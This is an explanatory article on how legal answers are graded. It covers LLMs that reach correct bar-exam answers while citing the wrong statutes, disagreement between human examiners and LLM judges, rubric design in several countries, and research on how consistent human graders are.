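A program can easily check the statute that a legal argument cites. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) used this check to measure how often right answers cite the wrong statute.

Liao, who works at Taiwan's justice ministry, took 240 four-option questions from the 2022 and 2025 Taiwanese bar examinations and dropped two defective ones. For each of the remaining 238, he used two commercial solution manuals and the official database of laws to establish the correct option and the statutory provision that governs it. He then gave each question to each of four models five times. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not mention citations. The models usually cited statutes anyway, as the manuals do.

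A program extracted every citation and compared it with the governing provision. Each response fell into one of four groups, depending on whether its answer was right and whether it cited that provision at least once.

| Subject and model | Right answer, provision cited | Right answer, provision missed | Wrong answer, provision cited | Wrong answer, provision missed | Provision cited, among right answers | Provision cited, among wrong answers |
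|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil: Gemma-4-31B | 8.2 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 | 12 | 9 |
| Civil: LLaMA-3.3-70B | 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 | 5 | 10 |
| Civil: GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 59.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Civil: Qwen3.6 Flash | 41.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 55 | 48 |
| Criminal: Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 | 34 | 42 |
| Criminal: LLaMA-3.3-70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 | 40 | 40 |
| Criminal: GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 | 39 | 36 |
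| Criminal: Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 65 | 67 |

*All figures are percentages. The first four columns come from Liao, and the last two follow from them by division.*

Between 24 and 63 percent of all responses had the right answer but missed the governing provision. Grading by answer key alone would have given them all full marks. The opposite mismatch was common in criminal law, where 15 to 22 percent of responses cited the right provision but chose the wrong option.

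The last two columns show that models were hardly more likely to cite the governing provision when they got the answer right than when they got it wrong. In criminal law, LLaMA cited it in 40 percent of cases whether its answer was right or wrong.

Some correct answers missed the governing statute because they cited nothing, but in 18 to 41 percent of all responses, the answer was right and the model cited statutes but not the governing one. On one civil-law question governed by Article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the right option in all five runs. It made three citations each time, never to Article 1146, and most of the citations changed from run to run. A reader could not have told these answers from well-founded ones by their form. When Gemma cited anything in its correct civil-law answers, it cited about 2.3 provisions per response whether or not the governing one was among them.

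Liao then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models that they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number. The share of civil-law responses with an article citation fell from between 71 and 90 percent to about 5 percent for three of the models, and from 96 to 57 percent for Qwen. Accuracy changed by less than one point for the three and fell by 2.3 points for Qwen. If the models had relied on the citations to reach their answers, removing most of them should have reduced accuracy more. Liao concludes more cautiously that citations and answers can change separately in what a model writes, and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

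These percentages probably overstate the problem in written examinations. A candidate can solve a multiple-choice question by eliminating options, without identifying the governing rule. The matching was also strict, so a relevant alternative provision counted as a miss. Liao did not test the strongest models of 2026, and two of his four date from 2024. Qwen was the best of the four at naming the governing provision from the facts alone. It also missed the provision in the smallest share of its correct civil-law answers, so better knowledge of the statutes may shrink the gap.

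The method is cheap and doesn't require an expert to read each answer, which partly addresses the objection about cost. But it can show only that a citation is missing, not how many marks to deduct for it.

### The Thai scale and the question about directors

Thai bar examiners use an official scale that grades the result and the reasoning together. It has eight tiers, each covering a range of points out of 10. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) translate the tiers in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*.

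| Reasoning | Result matches the reference answer | Result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no tier |

On this scale, a wrong result with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points, more than a right result with unusable reasoning, which earns at most 1. The same good reasoning earns 7 or 8 points with the right result, so the result still matters a great deal.

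The regulation does not define "unusable", "acceptable" or "good", and examiners rely on training and experience to tell them apart. It also has no rule for a candidate who reaches the right result but leaves out the decisive provision. The lack of such a rule became important in a question about company directors.

Shareholders of an electrical goods company replace its directors on 26 February. The company registers the change on 28 February, but the official gazette has not yet published it. On 1 March, two of the former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. May the seller demand the price from the company? In a separate part, two of the new directors order refrigerators on the same day, and the company refuses delivery because the gazette has not published their appointment. May that seller claim damages?

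The answer to both parts is yes. In the first part, a company can normally rely on a registered change of directors under Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code. Section 1023/1 makes an exception for third parties who act in good faith, and nothing suggests that the seller knew of the change. In the second part, publication only gives notice to the public, and the new directors had authority without it. Each part is worth 5 points.

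Several candidates reached both results without naming Section 1023/1. One reasoned that outsiders could not yet be expected to know of the change, that buying refrigerators fell within the company's business, and that the law therefore protected the seller. This reasoning is close to the idea behind the exception but does not identify the exception. Examiner A gave the answer 1 point, B gave 7 and C gave 8.

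### Three examiners and 26 judges

The questions came from a mock examination held in early 2026 for 42 law students and legal practitioners. The researchers also secretly entered eight language models as candidates. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each wrote one question and its reference answer, then marked all 50 candidates' answers to it. For five of the candidates, one of them a model, the researchers had all three examiners mark every answer, which produced 15 answers with three human marks each.

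Twenty-six language models graded the same 15 answers. Every grader, human or model, had the question, the official scale, the reference answer and the candidate's text, and none saw another grader's marks. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not have the examiners practice on common scripts beforehand, because most benchmarks rely on experts who have not done so either.

Krippendorff's alpha for the three examiners was 0.36 over all 15 answers. It was −0.34 on the five answers to the question about directors, which means the examiners agreed less than would be expected by chance. On the ten answers to the other two questions, where the researchers consider the scale explicit, it was 0.75. For the three leading models that the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, alpha was 0.77 overall and 0.75 on the same ten answers.

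The paper's abstract gives the number of contested answers as five, but the paper describes a dispute over only three of the five answers to the directors question. Without those three, alpha over the remaining 12 answers is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three models.

| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
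|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

B and C gave the three answers 6 to 8 points, while A gave them 1 or 2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified each judge by its average on these answers. Twenty-two of the 26 judges averaged at least 5 points, all within the majority's range of 6 to 8 or no more than a point outside it. Sixteen were inside the range, four below it and two above it. Three more averaged between 4.5 and 4.8.

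Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came near examiner A, with an average mark of 2.3. It was as strict as A on two of the answers but gave the other one a mark of 5.5, and its marks over all 15 answers correlated with A's at only 0.22. No judge consistently reproduced A's minority reading. The models that marked like the majority included large and small ones from several developers, and the models that had scored best when taking the exam were no closer to A.

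Graders on the majority's side still differed in how they judged the reasoning. On the first answer, B and C rated it good, while the three leading models rated it only acceptable. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for a different reason. It described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its written justifications, but still chose the tier for good reasoning because the result was right, which is the outcome-based assessment the scale was designed to prevent.

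Graders can also give similar marks while disagreeing about the result. Examiner B and Claude both gave 4 points to one answer to another question. B thought the result was wrong and the reasoning good, while Claude thought the result was right and the reasoning only somewhat acceptable.

### Were both readings legitimate?

Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider A's strict reading and the majority's lenient one equally consistent with the regulation. An answer that omits a decisive provision earns at most 1 point if the omission makes the reasoning unusable, and 7 or 8 if it is only a flaw in otherwise good reasoning.

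There are reasons to doubt that the two are equal. The regulation requires examiners to score each issue separately when a question has several, and Section 1023/1 matters only to the first part of this question. On the second part, a right result with acceptable reasoning would earn at least 2.5 of the 5 points. A gave the first answer a total of 1, so A either found the reasoning on the second part unusable too or did not score the parts separately. B, who wrote the reference answer that relies on Section 1023/1, was one of the two lenient examiners.

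The graders may have been disagreeing about different omissions. On the second contested answer, A objected that the candidate ignored the difference between registration and publication and reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route". Claude credited the same candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro noted that the candidate had not named it. In the published translation of the first answer, the candidate cites only Section 66, on a company's purposes, by number. Yet A and all three leading models described the answer as invoking Section 1023. They may have recognized the rule from its content or wrongly believed that the candidate had cited it.

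### How choosing a judge can remove the minority view

Benchmark developers commonly choose an LLM judge by how closely it agrees with several examiners' average mark. On the first contested answer, that average is 5.3, a mark none of the three examiners gave. It is closer to B's mark (1.7 points away) than to A's (4.3 points away) because two of the three examiners were lenient.

The effect on the choice of judge can be calculated from the published marks. Two hypothetical judges both give B's marks on the 12 uncontested answers. On the other three, one gives B's marks and the other gives A's. Over all 15 answers, the lenient judge's marks differ from the examiners' average by a mean of 0.7 points and correlate with it at 0.87. The strict judge's marks differ by 1.1 points and correlate at 0.69. A developer would choose the lenient judge and report high agreement with experts, and readers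 would not learn that one expert in three would have failed answers that the judge passed.

The result also depends on how developers measure agreement. A judge that copied all of A's marks would have a correlation of 0.89 with the average, slightly above the 0.87 for a copy of B, because A used a wider range of marks than B or C and so had more influence on how the average rose and fell. In points, however, the copy of A would be twice as far from the average as the copy of B. Measuring distance therefore reliably favours judges that mark like the majority, but correlation can sometimes hide a judge's strictness.

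Selecting models for their agreement with the examiners explains why a developer would be unlikely to notice or correct the bias. It does not explain why the 26 models leaned the same way, because the researchers did not choose them on that basis. One possible cause is that LLM judges tend to overlook faulty steps when the result is right, as GPT-5.4 Mini did openly. Another is that the lenient reading is the usual one among examiners, and the models learned it from ordinary legal writing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

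The fifteen answers show that trained examiners with identical materials can differ by seven points out of ten, and that LLM judges can have a high alpha without covering the range of expert opinion. Fifteen is too few to show how often either happens. The 95 percent interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The examiners' split comes from three answers to one question, and the researchers identified the gap in the scale only after seeing the examiners disagree.

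One strict examiner out of three also cannot show how common the strict reading is. With so small a sample, the usual calculation puts the true share anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. The 26 judges are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding more models to a jury helps little for this reason. If each judge had a one-in-three chance of taking A's view, the chance that none would is about 1 in 38,000 if all 26 were independent, but 13 percent if they amounted to only five independent opinions.

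A more informative experiment would include the strict reading in the instructions and test whether the judges followed it. If they did, the one-sidedness would come from a gap in the scale, which examiners could fix by deciding in advance how many points to deduct for a missing provision.

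## How is a legal argument turned into points?

A rubric for the Thai question about directors could have specified in advance how many points to deduct for a missing provision. But someone has to decide what goes into the rubric, and those decisions can turn a fail into a pass as easily as a lenient examiner can.

In October 2026, Nagl surveyed these decisions and the German legal rules that limit them. Nagl also builds rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may bias the survey in their favor.

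### What earns a point

A rubric can give points for a bare result, for spotting an issue, or for arguing that the facts meet a legal requirement.

The Brazilian bar examination publishes its point tables, which mix these approaches. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) builds a benchmark, oab-bench, from 105 of the exam's written questions, with the official model answers and point tables. Candidates draft one legal document for 5 points and answer four shorter questions for 1.25 points each, and they need 6 of the 10 points to pass.

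One criminal-law question concerns a convicted man who has died. The correct answer to part A is "no", but candidates get no points for that word. They get 0.20 points for the principle that punishment cannot pass to another person, 0.35 for saying that death ends liability to punishment, and 0.10 for citing any one of three accepted provisions. The table also lists the totals an examiner may award. It includes every combination of the three amounts except 0.10 alone, so a candidate who only cites an accepted provision gets no points.

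Part B is about whether the man's daughter can still have his conviction reviewed. The table gives 0.50 of the 0.60 points for stating that a review is possible even after death, so a candidate can get most of the points by guessing correctly.

A different weakness of giving points for spotting issues is that it encourages long lists. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 850 tasks from Chinese legal practice. In 60 of these, a client tells a confused and incomplete story, and the model has to ask about the missing facts. A question that could decide whether a claim exists, such as whether a borrower personally signed the loan document, earns 3 points. A question that affects how much someone owes earns 2, and one about a detail earns 1. The instructions require at least 25 questions, while the average rubric contains about nine items, so a model loses little by asking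 about everything. Deductions for vague or irrelevant questions only partly correct this.

Most of the other *PLawBench* tasks give points for argument. In one, a man generates images of a chair with AI prompts, and other people later make a similar chair. The rubric gives 10 points for examining whether copyright protects the images by applying each legal requirement, such as originality, to what the man did. It gives another 10 for examining whether the defendants infringed the copyright. Nagl recommends rubric items like these because points for results alone reward guessing and penalize candidates who argue soundly for a different result.

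Points for argument can still depend on the conclusion, although Shi and colleagues intend them not to. In the infringement step, the answer is expected to mention that the chair differs significantly from the images. A candidate who argued well that the two were similar enough to infringe would miss those points.

### Yes-or-no items and graded levels

Each part of a Brazilian answer earns either all of its points or none. The Thai scale has graded levels, and the examiner chooses a mark within each level. Yes-or-no items leave less room for disagreement, but Nagl points out that this is partly because they discard information.

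Suppose the rubric for the question about the letters gives three points for applying the rules to the dates, and a candidate correctly says when the withdrawal arrived but omits when the buyer posted the acceptance. A yes-or-no item gives that candidate no points. A graded item allows one or two, and examiners may differ over which. The rubric could also split the item into three, with one point each for the date of the withdrawal, the date of the acceptance and the comparison between them. The candidate would then get one point, and examiners would have little reason to disagree.

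A rubric can split an argument into too many points. If it gives a point for every date mentioned, a candidate can earn those points by copying facts from the question, while comparing the dates, which requires using the rules, is only one item among many. Nagl reports that dividing criteria more finely does not always improve grading, and suggests one item for each expected piece of legal work, with a few yes-or-no requirements under it.

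*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares the two approaches on texts that predict a court's decision. In one, the grader checks whether the text addresses each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. In the other, the grader gives the whole text a single score from 0 to 10. A text that gets about half of the issues right but predicts the wrong final order should receive about 3. If the issues were separate items of equal weight, the same text would earn about half of the points for them, and its writer could see which issues the text had missed.

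### General and task-specific criteria

General criteria, such as the quality of the subsumption in *BenGER*, require no extra work when someone adds a new case, and they let the grader credit a good argument that nobody expected. But the grader has to work out what good subsumption looks like in each case, usually from the reference answer. The Thai examiners likewise had to decide for themselves what counted as "good" reasoning.

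A task-specific rubric lists beforehand what an answer to a particular question should say to earn points. For the letters, graders would check whether the answer says that the buyer posted the acceptance on 3 June, before the withdrawal arrived on 4 June. Two graders can easily agree on whether an answer contains this. However, the rubric is useless for any other question, and it tends to favor the solution its writer had in mind.

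In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, every case analysis has the same four parts: the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. Experts then wrote scoring items specific to each case. The benchmark has about 12,500 items, or roughly 15 for a typical case.

Each task took about three hours of expert time, including the facts, the reference answer and the rubric. For 850 tasks, that is about 2,550 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The time matters less when many people answer the same question, because three hours spread over 200 examination scripts is less than a minute per script.

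Whether rubrics make human examiners agree with one another, and whether they help LLM judges, are separate questions from what the rubrics contain.

### Weights, structure and style

Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect of weights with a question about who owns the lottery winnings of a couple who divorced on paper but went on living together. One answer correctly concluded that each owns half. A grader without a rubric gave it 76.5 points out of 80, and a grader with a rubric gave it 49.

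| Part of the answer | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 | 10 |
| Facts | 20 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 30 | 24 |
| Statutes | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 49 |

The answer lost 31 points, 15 of them for statutes it did not cite. Without the points for citing statutes, it would have earned 44 out of 60, or 73 percent instead of 61. The example shows how much the choice of weights matters, but not which mark an experienced examiner would have given.

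A missing citation matters much less in the Brazilian table for the question about the dead man, where the article is worth only 0.10 of the 0.65 points in part A. At that rate, the Thai candidates would have lost less than one of the five points for that part of their question by leaving out Section 1023/1, if the examiner accepted the rest of their reasoning.

Pires and colleagues also instruct their LLM judge to treat the two kinds of mismatch differently. An answer with a sound argument but the wrong article keeps the points for the argument, while one with the right article but a wrong argument should normally earn nothing for either. This is a reasonable way to mark the answers Liao found that were right but cited the wrong statutes. Pires and colleagues based their instructions on online material, mostly videos, from lawyers, instructors and successful candidates, so the rule is not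 official.

Examiners also have to decide how many points to give for structure and style. In one of the Brazilian documents, a criminal complaint, correct structure is worth 0.10 of 5 points, or 2 percent. Nagl cites a German proposal to reserve 15 to 25 percent of the marks for structure, the opinion style and language. At the upper end, a well-organized answer with hardly any subsumption could get a quarter of the marks. Nagl prefers to give credit for method within each section of the solution, so that candidates earn it only by applying the method to the legal question at hand.

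For legal documents, Shi and colleagues give form a weight of less than 10 percent, but they also deduct 10 points each time a document breaks a standard of format, wording or completeness. These deductions can therefore exceed the points available for good form.

### Who writes the rubric

Under German law, examiners set their own standards for a task and must apply them equally to every script. Nagl concludes that the examiner should write the rubric, or at least review and adopt it, before grading starts. If the examiner finds a mistake in the rubric during grading, he or she needs to recheck the scripts already graded against the corrected version.

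Shi and colleagues used 39 legal experts. One expert drafted each case and its reference answer, and a second reviewed them without knowing who wrote them. Senior experts settled any remaining disputes, and professors at two universities checked a fifth of the finished cases.

A language model could write a first draft of the rubric much more cheaply. In one Korean benchmark that Nagl lists, a model generated the rubrics from experts' solutions, and attorneys reviewed only 27 percent of them. But a sample solution does not contain everything a rubric needs. It rarely gives the points each step deserves, the amount a student can be expected to write in the time available, or the other solutions that are equally good. The language model has to invent whatever is missing, so Nagl wants the draft to mark which criteria come from the solution and which the model suggested.

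### Scoring answers P and Q

Answer P found a contract because it treated offers as irrevocable, while answer Q found none because it assumed that a posted acceptance counts only on arrival. A ten-point rubric for this question could look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | P | Q, judged by its own rule | Q, judged by the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names both issues: when the withdrawal and the acceptance take effect | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
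| States the rule on withdrawal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| States the rule on acceptance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies the rules to the dates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reaches a conclusion consistent with its own rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

P gets one point because its conclusion follows from its own rule, even though the rule is wrong. Q loses two points for its mistake about acceptance. Its comparison of the dates would be correct if an acceptance took effect on arrival, so an examiner who judges the later steps by Q's own rule gives Q 8 points.

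An examiner who judges the dates by the correct rule takes off another three points because Q compared the wrong date, which leaves Q with 5. If the last criterion also required the correct result instead of a consistent one, Q would fall to 4, and P would still have 1. With a pass mark of 5, Q could pass comfortably, just pass, or fail depending on how it is marked, although it made only one mistake about the law.

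All of these versions score Q above P. The Thai scale would too, but it gives at most 4 points for a wrong result, half of what Q gets in the more generous version.

German examiners must also convert the total to a grade on the 18-point scale. According to Nagl, they may not set a rigid pass standard that ignores how candidates do on average. Eight points out of ten on a difficult paper may deserve a better grade than eight on an easy one.

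### Counting one mistake twice

Q's treatment of the dates is a follow-on error, a step that is wrong only because it builds on an earlier mistake in the same answer. German examination law does not allow examiners to count the same mistake twice. Nagl cites a 2018 judgment by an administrative court in Braunschweig that held that penalizing a follow-on error again is impermissible double counting (*Doppelverwertung*). An examiner who took two points from Q for the wrong rule and three more for applying it would be double counting in this way.

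The rule does not settle Q's exact mark. In 2024, an administrative court in Lüneburg left it to the examiner to judge how much weight a follow-on error still carries. Some flexibility is reasonable because an early mistake can make the rest of a case easier. For example, a candidate who wrongly decides that a claim is out of time may avoid all the difficult questions about damages, and so not show any ability to answer them.

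The examiner could still deduct points for a new mistake unrelated to Q's wrong rule about acceptance, such as misreading the facts and writing that the withdrawal arrived on 8 June.

Some *PLawBench* rubrics are stricter. When one legal question must be settled before another, they give points for the reasoning only if the answer takes the steps in the right order. In one case, a buyer wants a refund of 50,000 yuan for cryptocurrency mining machines that were not the agreed model. The expected solution first finds the contract void, because the authorities restrict such sales, and then deals with the refund and interest on that basis. A model treated the contract as valid and argued for a refund because the seller had broken it. Shi and colleagues criticize both this initial mistake and the model's handling of the refund and interest. Under the German rule, an examiner would have to ask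 whether the later steps were wrong only because of the first.

The strict approach has some merit, because a lawyer who overlooks that a contract is void can give a client useless advice even if the rest of it is consistent. But it makes the scores a weaker measure of how well a model can handle the later steps. Shi and colleagues report that the reasoning scores of leading models, such as GPT-5, were about 6 to 8 percent lower on tasks with a required order. They take this as evidence that ordered reasoning is harder for the models, but a rule that withholds points for steps out of order would also lower the scores.

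### Sound solutions that the examiner did not expect

A defensible alternative is a sound solution that differs from the reference answer. A candidate cannot know which side the examiner prefers when the law is unsettled.

In Germany, examinations that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. Nagl traces the rule that examiners may not mark a defensible solution as wrong to Federal Constitutional Court decisions from 1991. The rule protects only candidates who give weighty reasons and argue consistently. If a candidate sues, the court can fully review whether the examiner broke the rule, but it has much less power to review the examiner's opinion of how persuasive or well structured the answer was. The candidate is therefore entitled to have the solution accepted as defensible, but not to a particular mark for it.

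It is easy to write a rubric for a disagreement that affects only one step, because graders can give the same points for a reasoned decision on either side. It is much harder when the decision determines what the candidate has to discuss next.

Suppose step A, worth 4 points, is to decide whether the parties made a contract. Step B, worth 6, is to decide what damages the seller owes for breaking it. The law on step A is unsettled. In the examiner's solution, the examiner finds a contract and goes on to damages. A candidate argues soundly that there was no contract and stops there, because without one there is no breach to discuss.

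On the original rubric, this candidate can get at most 4 points out of 10, and so fails even though the examiner has not marked the solution as wrong. The examiner could instead treat step B as not applicable and grade the answer out of 4. A perfect answer to step A alone would then get the same full marks as an answer that solved both steps, for less than half of the work.

Neither total is fair. The examiner can ask any candidate who stops at step A to add an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*) that discusses damages in case the court disagrees, so that all candidates can earn all 10 points. Alternatively, the examiner can write separate criteria for the shorter solution, also worth 10 points, which might demand a fuller treatment of the arguments for and against a contract. Nagl recommends that alternative sets of criteria reward equal quality rather than equal length. The examiner has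 to judge what counts as equal quality, since no formula can determine it.

A grader also has to record why a step is missing. A candidate may leave step B blank because they soundly ended the case at step A, ended it there by mistake, or ran out of time. Only the first answer is defensible. The second contains a mistake that affects the rest of the answer, and the third is incomplete. A rubric that allows only "met" and "not met" gives all three the same zero for step B.

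Even a detailed rubric cannot list every sound solution in advance, so Nagl would send unforeseen ones to the examiner, which works only if someone notices them. Shi and colleagues tell their LLM judge to look for the rubric's wording or something substantially identical, to score each item independently and not to draw inferences. These instructions make the grading more predictable, but they give the judge no way to recognize a good argument that the rubric omits.

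### Mistakes that should fail an answer

A candidate could answer the question about the letters perfectly and then advise the buyer to backdate the acceptance as a precaution. The ten-point rubric would still give this answer full marks, because its criteria check only for things a good answer should include, and so none of them penalizes advice to forge a document.

A disqualifying error is a mistake serious enough to fail an answer whatever points it earns elsewhere. Adding up points will miss such errors unless the rubric has a separate rule for them. In a Polish experiment that Nagl describes, an LLM judge given the official criteria gave high marks to judgments that the examiners had failed for such errors.

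For a serious error, a rubric can deduct points, cap the grade or cancel all the points. Shi and colleagues use two of these methods. When a model drafts a legal document, it loses 10 points for each false, misquoted or invalid provision. When it questions a client, it loses all its points if it encourages the client to falsify evidence.

On a task worth 100 points, an answer that would otherwise get 90 still gets 80 after a 10-point deduction for one invented statute, which is probably enough to pass. Cancelling all the points fails the answer, but gives an otherwise excellent answer the same score as a blank page. Capping the grade just below a pass avoids both problems, and examiners can still report the original total to show what the candidate did well.

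Deciding which errors belong on the list is harder. Nagl reports that German examiners disagree about this and are therefore asked in the literature to define such errors in each grading sheet before they start. Some errors are easy to agree on, such as inventing a statute, but whether to list others depends on what the examination is for. One examiner might accept Q's mistake about posted acceptances as an ordinary slip, while another might think that nobody should pass a contracts examination without knowing that rule. A candidate can also make a serious mistake that nobody thought to list. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether a list of disqualifying errors would have caught the ones in the Polish judgments.

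Some disqualifications are unrelated to legal ability. In the Brazilian examination, a candidate who puts an identifying mark on the final text fails automatically, because examiners are supposed to grade without knowing whose work it is. Researchers who want a benchmark to measure legal reasoning have good reason to record such failures separately.

### Judgment and persuasiveness

Some qualities of a good legal answer may not fit into a list of criteria. For example, two answers can both contain every item in a rubric, but one deals briefly with the easy issues and concentrates on the point that will decide the case, while the other gives every issue the same space and leaves the reader to work out what matters. Both would get full marks, although a senior lawyer would prefer the first.

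Adding more criteria to the rubric would not necessarily help. An examiner could add a point for "concentrates on the main issue", but would then have to decide how much concentration is enough, which is the kind of judgment the rubric was meant to replace. Persuasiveness is even harder to define in advance because it depends on how the parts of an argument work together.

Some German grading schemes respond by reserving some points for the examiner's overall impression. Nagl rejects this because a second examiner cannot check why a candidate received those points. Nagl instead suggests a small overall component, worth perhaps a tenth of the points. The examiner could use it to reward a good sense of which issues matter, or a sound solution not covered by the rubric, but would have to give a written reason each time.

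For the letters, that would mean nine points for the listed criteria and one for overall quality. One point is enough to separate two otherwise equal answers, and an examiner who uses it badly cannot change the score much. But it is too little if judgment and persuasiveness account for most of the difference between an excellent lawyer and an adequate one. A larger share would reflect these qualities better but bring back much of the disagreement that rubrics are supposed to reduce. Nagl lists this combination among the designs that still need testing.

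## How far do human examiners agree, and does comparing answers help?

Examiners who mark the same law script often differ by several points, and sometimes disagree about whether it passes. Averaging several marks or using a detailed marking scheme reduces these differences. Some researchers have dropped marks and ask only which of two answers is better.

### From one professor to seventeen

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, studied a one-hour contracts question that 16 US law schools had included in their final examinations. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. (Nagl says there were 17 professors.) The reliability of these grades was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all of them.

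A simple model explains the gap between the two figures. It treats each grade as the average grade a very large panel would give, plus the individual professor's error. A reliability of 0.58 means that real differences between essays account for 58 percent of the variation in grades, and error for the other 42 percent. Averaging the grades of *k* professors divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the real differences unchanged, so the reliability of the average is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.42 ÷ *k*). For any single-grader reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

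| Number of professors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average grade | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Klein and Hart concluded that the professors agreed closely. But one professor normally grades each student, so what matters to students is the reliability of a single professor's grade, which was 0.58. Adding two professors would raise it to 0.81, and adding another 14 would raise it only to 0.96.

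The formula assumes that the professors' errors are independent. If they all overrate long answers, averaging their grades won't remove that bias, however many professors take part.

### Fifteen German scripts

Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every correction a different grade"), had 23 people each mark ten of 15 scripts, so 15 or 16 people marked each script. The scripts came from a practice examination in administrative law for third-semester students in Munich. The correctors had a model solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld asked them to mark as they normally would. Universities also use first-time correctors for such examinations, so some of the 23 may not have marked before.

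On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. One script received marks ranging from 4, the lowest pass, to 14, in the second-highest of the seven grades.

The gap between the highest and lowest marks grows with the number of correctors, so it overstates how much two correctors would typically differ. Two correctors picked at random would still differ by about two points on average. In Hufeld's published marks, a third of all pairs of correctors differ by three points or more, which is enough to require a third marking in Bavaria's state examination. In 23 percent of pairs, one corrector passes the script and the other fails it.

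Some correctors were stricter than others. Two who marked the same ten scripts gave averages of 4.7 and 8.4 points. But differences in strictness explain only about 25 to 35 percent of the variation among marks for the same script, according to a calculation from the published marks. Most of the variation comes from correctors judging particular scripts differently. One corrector gave the lowest mark of all to one script and the joint highest to another.

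Hufeld also calculated intraclass correlations for three sets of five scripts, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.86.

| Scripts | Lowest and highest average mark in the set | Average standard deviation of the marks for one script | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3.8 and 8.9 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 6–10 | 3.0 and 14.1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 11–15 | 3.5 and 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The correctors disagreed by as many points on the second set of scripts as on the first, although Hufeld suggests that they agree more about some scripts than others. The second set has a higher correlation because it contains both very good and very bad scripts, and the same two-point disagreement lowers the correlation less when the scripts are further apart. A reliability figure therefore depends on the mix of scripts as well as the graders, and a researcher who picks scripts from across the whole scale, as Hufeld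 did, will tend to get a higher figure than one who uses scripts of similar quality.

### What a marking scheme changes

In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 16 scripts from another Munich practice examination in administrative law. All 14 correctors received an outline of the solution. Eight also received a scheme that gave points for each section and a table for converting the total into a grade. The correctors did not know there were two groups.

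| | Six correctors without the scheme | Eight correctors with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between highest and lowest mark | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| The same gap for scripts that averaged below 4 points | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Average variance | 4.96 | 1.46 |
| Average mark | 6.07 | 5.89 |

The scheme greatly narrowed the range of marks, especially for the weakest scripts. One of these received marks from 0 to 6 without the scheme, and only 2s and 3s with it. Its average mark was almost the same in both cases, so the average alone would not have shown the disagreement.

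Averaging helps here too, but it takes more correctors. The variance was 4.96 without the scheme and 1.46 with it, so the average of three or four correctors without the scheme would be about as consistent as one corrector with it.

These results come from one examination and a few correctors, and the scheme's author had years of experience with such schemes. Agreement also doesn't prove that the marks are right. If a scheme overlooks a sound solution, everyone who follows it may give that solution too few points. The correctors with the scheme came closer to the course leader's marks, but he had written the scheme and used it himself.

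Nagl reports that rubrics help most when examiners write them for the specific task and combine them with sample answers or training. Examiners with the same rubric still differ in strictness and in how they interpret its criteria. In one British study of law marking, examiners who shared criteria but had not discussed how to apply them gave inconsistent marks.

### Length, handwriting and marks already seen

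Examiners may agree partly for reasons that have little to do with law. Klein and Hart found that the professors' average grade correlated at 0.56 with answer length and 0.25 with handwriting quality. A longer answer may discuss more issues, so the first correlation doesn't prove bias, but the second is harder to explain on legal grounds.

Two people without legal training also graded the essays, and their average grade correlated with the professors' at 0.63. Perhaps a layperson can recognize a well-organized argument, or perhaps lawyers and laypeople both like fluent writing.

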